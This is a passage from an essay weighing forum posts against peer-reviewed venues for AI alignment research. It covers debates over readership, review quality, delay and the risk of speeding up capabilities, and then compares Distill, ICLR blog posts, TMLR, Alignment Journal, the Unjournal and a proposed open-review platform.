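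He also offered a more cynical explanation, that researchers who don't publish face little competition because newcomers to their topic have to talk to them first. Others objected that anybody can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas many journals charge for access. But one commenter in mainstream machine learning found research on LessWrong harder to understand than academic papers, and had heard the same from others in the field. Another had shown posts to people in machine learning, who found too little code or mathematics in them to judge whether the arguments were right or wrong.

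In *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion*, Waschke-Wischedag (2023) argues that authors who publish only on the forums also give up free expert criticism. His example is an influential post on interest rates as evidence about the arrival of advanced AI. He thought many economists would have rejected it because central banks largely control interest rates. Reviewers at an economics journal would probably have made the authors answer that objection, whether or not it is right.

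He also thinks policymakers trust academic work more, which is plausible, but he gives no data. One reply proposed an experiment in which policymakers would rate the same content presented as a preprint and as a forum post. The results would be a better basis for advice than impressions.

His critics disputed that academic publication brings more readers. One estimated that a forum post gets about ten times as many readers as an academic paper that took the same effort, and warned that a post that only links to a long PDF loses about 80% of the usual audience. An academic answered that researchers can publish a paper and also summarise it on the forum, and that reaching one leading expert may matter more than reaching many casual readers. The two sides were partly discussing different work, since the critic thought only a small minority of forum posts fit an existing scientific field.

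Waschke-Wischedag favours journals less strongly than his title suggests. He points to Aubrey de Grey, an amateur mathematician who made progress on a famous problem about colouring the plane and posted the result on arXiv, where mathematicians took it up at once. (Waschke-Wischedag says that no journal ever published it, but the small journal *Geombinatorics* did.) An outsider's preprint can therefore get serious attention, but de Grey had a definite answer to a question that mathematicians already cared about, and few alignment posts have that advantage.

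### What does it cost?

Steven Byrnes, whose series on brain-like AGI had been rejected by arXiv, gave the fullest reply to Krueger. He accepted that some projects belong at conferences but thought that, for others, preparing a conference paper would cut the amount of useful research by half or more, especially if it changed what people chose to work on. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work. He reached neuroscientists by contacting them directly, and one author told him that he might be the first person, other than collaborators and referees, to have read a certain paper closely.

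David Manheim, who had helped turn two forum posts into papers, answered that publication is a public good. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. He also thought some researchers believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly tell them that somebody else had already done the work. He doubted many people could copy Byrnes, who was unusually energetic about contacting academics and had the advantage of a PhD.

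The public-good argument is sound, but it also applies to the research that formal publication displaces. If a paper takes a month that its author would have spent on a new result, other people lose that result. So the answer depends on the project. A finished experiment that needs only a related-work section and some tidying is a good candidate for a conference, while an early idea that may be wrong is a poor one. Manheim suggested that everybody should publish formally at least once, if only to learn how, which seems worth the effort because they could then do it again when a project suits it.

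Delay is a weaker objection to formal publication than it used to be. A researcher who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called the wait for peer review an "insane slowdown". The main machine learning conferences take about four months to decide, but they allow authors to post a preprint in the meantime, so readers don't have to wait. arXiv's computer science section now accepts surveys and position papers only after peer review, but authors can still post these on a forum first.

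The complaint about unsuitable reviewers is harder to dismiss. Alignment Journal, a new venue that published its plans in April 2026, argues that traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it. It also says that machine learning conferences have rushed, weakly motivated reviewers and favour short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding. A new journal has an interest in finding fault with existing venues, but even a commenter who supported Krueger called conference reviewing "atrocious". A conference reviewer may be no better able than a forum reader to judge a theory of idealised agents, and may be less interested in it.

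The former neuroscientist also complained that experts discuss journal articles in private and blog posts in public. This is only partly true in machine learning, because ICLR publishes its reviews. Authors can also put a paper on a forum and invite comments. Alignment Journal expects public reviewing to make authors and reviewers less honest and more defensive, and notes that readers have to work through disputes that the two sides settled ten messages later.

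### Could publication speed up dangerous capabilities?

Another reason some researchers keep work away from conferences is that they fear people who want to make AI more powerful will use it. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out this problem for mechanistic interpretability in 2023.

They said such research could increase capabilities by directly producing a better network, giving somebody the idea for one, or supplying tools that speed up the testing of new designs. They knew of no case of the first but had two examples of the second, both papers on improving AI systems whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation. (Induction heads are parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text.) They said most advances in AI had come from trial and error and general insights, without any detailed understanding of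 networks. But they suspected that interpretability would become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety.

Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommended showing the riskiest findings only to a few trusted people at first and publishing the rest widely. The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much to hold back. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a large interpretability community that shared its results only internally. Neel Nanda thought research too harmful to publish was usually not worth doing, and that worrying about indirect effects would paralyse the field. He told beginners in particular to stop worrying, since an unsupervised first project is unlikely to produce a dangerous breakthrough. One commenter admired the Transformer Circuits work but thought publishing it had probably done harm.

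This is mostly an argument for secrecy, and forum posts are public. Hobbhahn and Chan ranked the options by audience, from a private document to a forum, then arXiv and finally a conference. They thought forum readers were the most likely of the public audiences to care about alignment, but noted that a popular post can spread beyond its usual readers. Nanda's work on grokking spread among academics after he described it on Twitter. The induction heads paper was on a public website for six months before it reached arXiv, so its influence is not clearly a downside of formal publication either.

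Leaving a result on a forum instead of publishing it formally may slow its spread a little, but the work loses outside critics. If a finding is dangerous enough for that delay to matter, its author should probably keep it off the forum too. A post is also hard to withdraw, because other people may have saved a copy.

### Are forums or journals better judges?

A critic of LessWrong complained that most posts are read only within a few days or weeks of publication, while papers gain readers as they gain citations. The critic guessed that interest in a paper peaks within its first year. They also objected that commenters tend to focus on a small point and miss the larger argument, and that research posts often cite little or no earlier work. A developer replied that he had neglected the design of the Alignment Forum and also thought it wasn't working well, though for different reasons.

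The complaint is fair about the front page, where a post has only a short time to attract votes, but less fair about the best work. Other LessWrong posts were still linking to the logit lens post in 2026, six years after it appeared. Plenty of academic papers never attract more than a few readers, as Byrnes's experience suggests.

The economist Robin Hanson has written about 100 academic publications and some 3,000 blog posts. In the discussion of Krueger's post, someone who had read Hanson for almost 20 years thought the blog was obviously the larger contribution, and couldn't say what many of the papers were about. The person who had raised the example replied that Hanson also submitted his ideas to formal review, and wondered what would happen to rigour if he only blogged. Because Hanson has done both, his example can't answer that question.

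LessWrong's annual review partly makes up for the short attention posts get. Each December since 2019, users have nominated posts from the previous calendar year, written reviews of them and voted. Every post is therefore at least eleven months old when people judge it, so reviewers can ask whether anybody used the idea, unlike peer reviewers, who see a paper before publication.

But the annual review covers fiction and advice as well as research, and it doesn't require anyone to check a proof or rerun an experiment. A post that becomes important after five years isn't reviewed again. Authors can also ignore the criticism, whereas a journal can refuse to publish until they address it. About two years after Krueger's post, a reader said it had marked a change in what the community valued and reported "significant movement" towards academic publication. The comment is useful, but it doesn't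 include the figures an editor would have asked for.

Peer review has its own failures. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same kind of small network performs a mathematical operation. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods had made their results incomparable. Each paper could look sound to its own reviewers because the problem appeared only when somebody read the two together.

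The clearest advantage of a journal is that at least two or three people with relevant knowledge should read every paper it accepts. A forum post may get a hundred careful readers or none. Alignment Journal similarly observes that a few informal research papers attract deep scrutiny while most get little expert review. An unknown author therefore has more to gain from a journal than Anthropic does, since people will examine Anthropic's work wherever it appears.

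### Distill and its successors

Distill, the journal that the Transformer Circuits thread grew out of, came closest to combining formal and web publishing. It opened in 2017 and arranged peer review for its interactive articles. In 2021 the editors paused it for a year, saying the break might become permanent, and it has not reopened.

Besides burning out, the volunteers were in the awkward position of spending much of their time helping authors improve articles they then had to accept or reject. Editors also had conflicts of interest because they wrote for the journal themselves. They advised authors to publish independently, which was reasonable for researchers with an audience and a web designer but gave others no replacement for the journal's review or DOI.

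ICLR started a blog post track in 2022. Authors submit posts that explain, test or extend existing research, and reviewers assess them on OpenReview. The conference hosts accepted posts on its own site, with suggested citations. The track suits replications and explanations of other people's results, which forum authors often write. It isn't meant for new methods, and a hiring committee is unlikely to value a post there as much as a conference paper.

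New results fit better in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that opened in 2022. It takes submissions all year and publishes its reviews. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether it would interest some readers, so the paper doesn't need to be a major advance. TMLR also takes surveys, and published a long review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety in 2024. Acceptance by TMLR should satisfy arXiv's new rule for surveys.

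Alignment theory has had its own venue since 22 October 2026, when MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the new journal was open to everybody. From the start, the journal was presented as a venue for foundational research that existing ones serve badly. Its editorial and advisory boards include people known to forum readers, such as Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, and professors from several disciplines, so authors should have less trouble with reviewers who don't know the subject.

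The journal pays its reviewers. Under one schedule in its April plans, reviewers would get $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for an excellent review. They would get another $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary. A reviewer who finished an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600. The journal thought an average of about $3,000 a paper was reasonable, given that a typical research paper in the US costs at least $50,000 to produce. Some government researchers can't accept the money, and the journal acknowledges in its plans that payment may look odd to other academics.

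The public summary, which the April plans call a "reviewer abstract", is the more original idea. One reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses for people deciding whether to read it. In a trial at a conference, a reviewer called one paper's main result useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", which authors seldom say about their own work. Authors can ask for changes to the summary and, if they can't agree, withdraw the paper.

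The journal's scope is narrower than its name suggests. It requires claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". It rejects without review most capability tests, benchmark papers and interpretability findings that lack a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Much of the Transformer Circuits thread would not meet this standard. The journal also doesn't plan to support interactive articles, because its editors consider the benefit too small for the effort. It welcomes negative results, including refutations of published work.

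Alignment Journal requires submissions to be on a preprint server such as arXiv or PhilPapers already, but it makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server won't take, which can include surveys. When it opened, the journal listed four papers under review, one of them a survey of the weaknesses of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Two of the four had no reviewers yet. The journal's April plans were to pay reviewers but not editors, and at Distill it was the editors who burnt out. Alignment Journal does have software and operations staff, which should help as long as its funding lasts.

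Authors can also seek a review without submitting to a journal. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that is already public and publishes their reviews. It concentrates on economics, forecasting and policy, including AI governance, according to its *Research candidates for evaluation*. It would suit a report on AI regulation much better than a paper about neural networks.

Lan and colleagues would go further and keep review open indefinitely. They propose a platform, which they compare to an extended LessWrong, with pages for individual claims about how networks work. Researchers could add replications, failed experiments and objections at any time, and build a public record of their reviews. The platform would also track which claims depend on which assumptions, and if somebody disproved an assumption, it would notify everyone following the claims that depend on it.

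That might have exposed the conflict between the two peer-reviewed studies sooner. But it depends on people doing work that currently earns them little, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited any users. It also would not make citing easier by itself, because a page that anyone can revise at any time needs numbered versions.

| Arrangement | Found | Indexed | Fixed | Accepted as a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
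| Distill | Yes | Yes, by DOI | Yes | Yes, but closed to new work |
| ICLR blog posts | Yes | Less reliably than papers | Partly | Reviewed, with less standing than a paper |
| TMLR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment Journal | Yes | DOIs planned | Yes | Peer-reviewed, but with no reputation yet |
| The Unjournal | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | Public evaluations help |
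| Lan and colleagues' platform | Not built | Not built | Only with numbered versions | Unknown |

Distill's closure has affected long interactive papers on interpretability the most, because no active venue publishes them in their original form. Researchers can still submit a static version to TMLR, keep the interactive one on their own site and ask readers to cite the reviewed paper. Short updates are harder to publish formally, because most are too slight for a journal and don't suit the ICLR track unless they examine earlier research.
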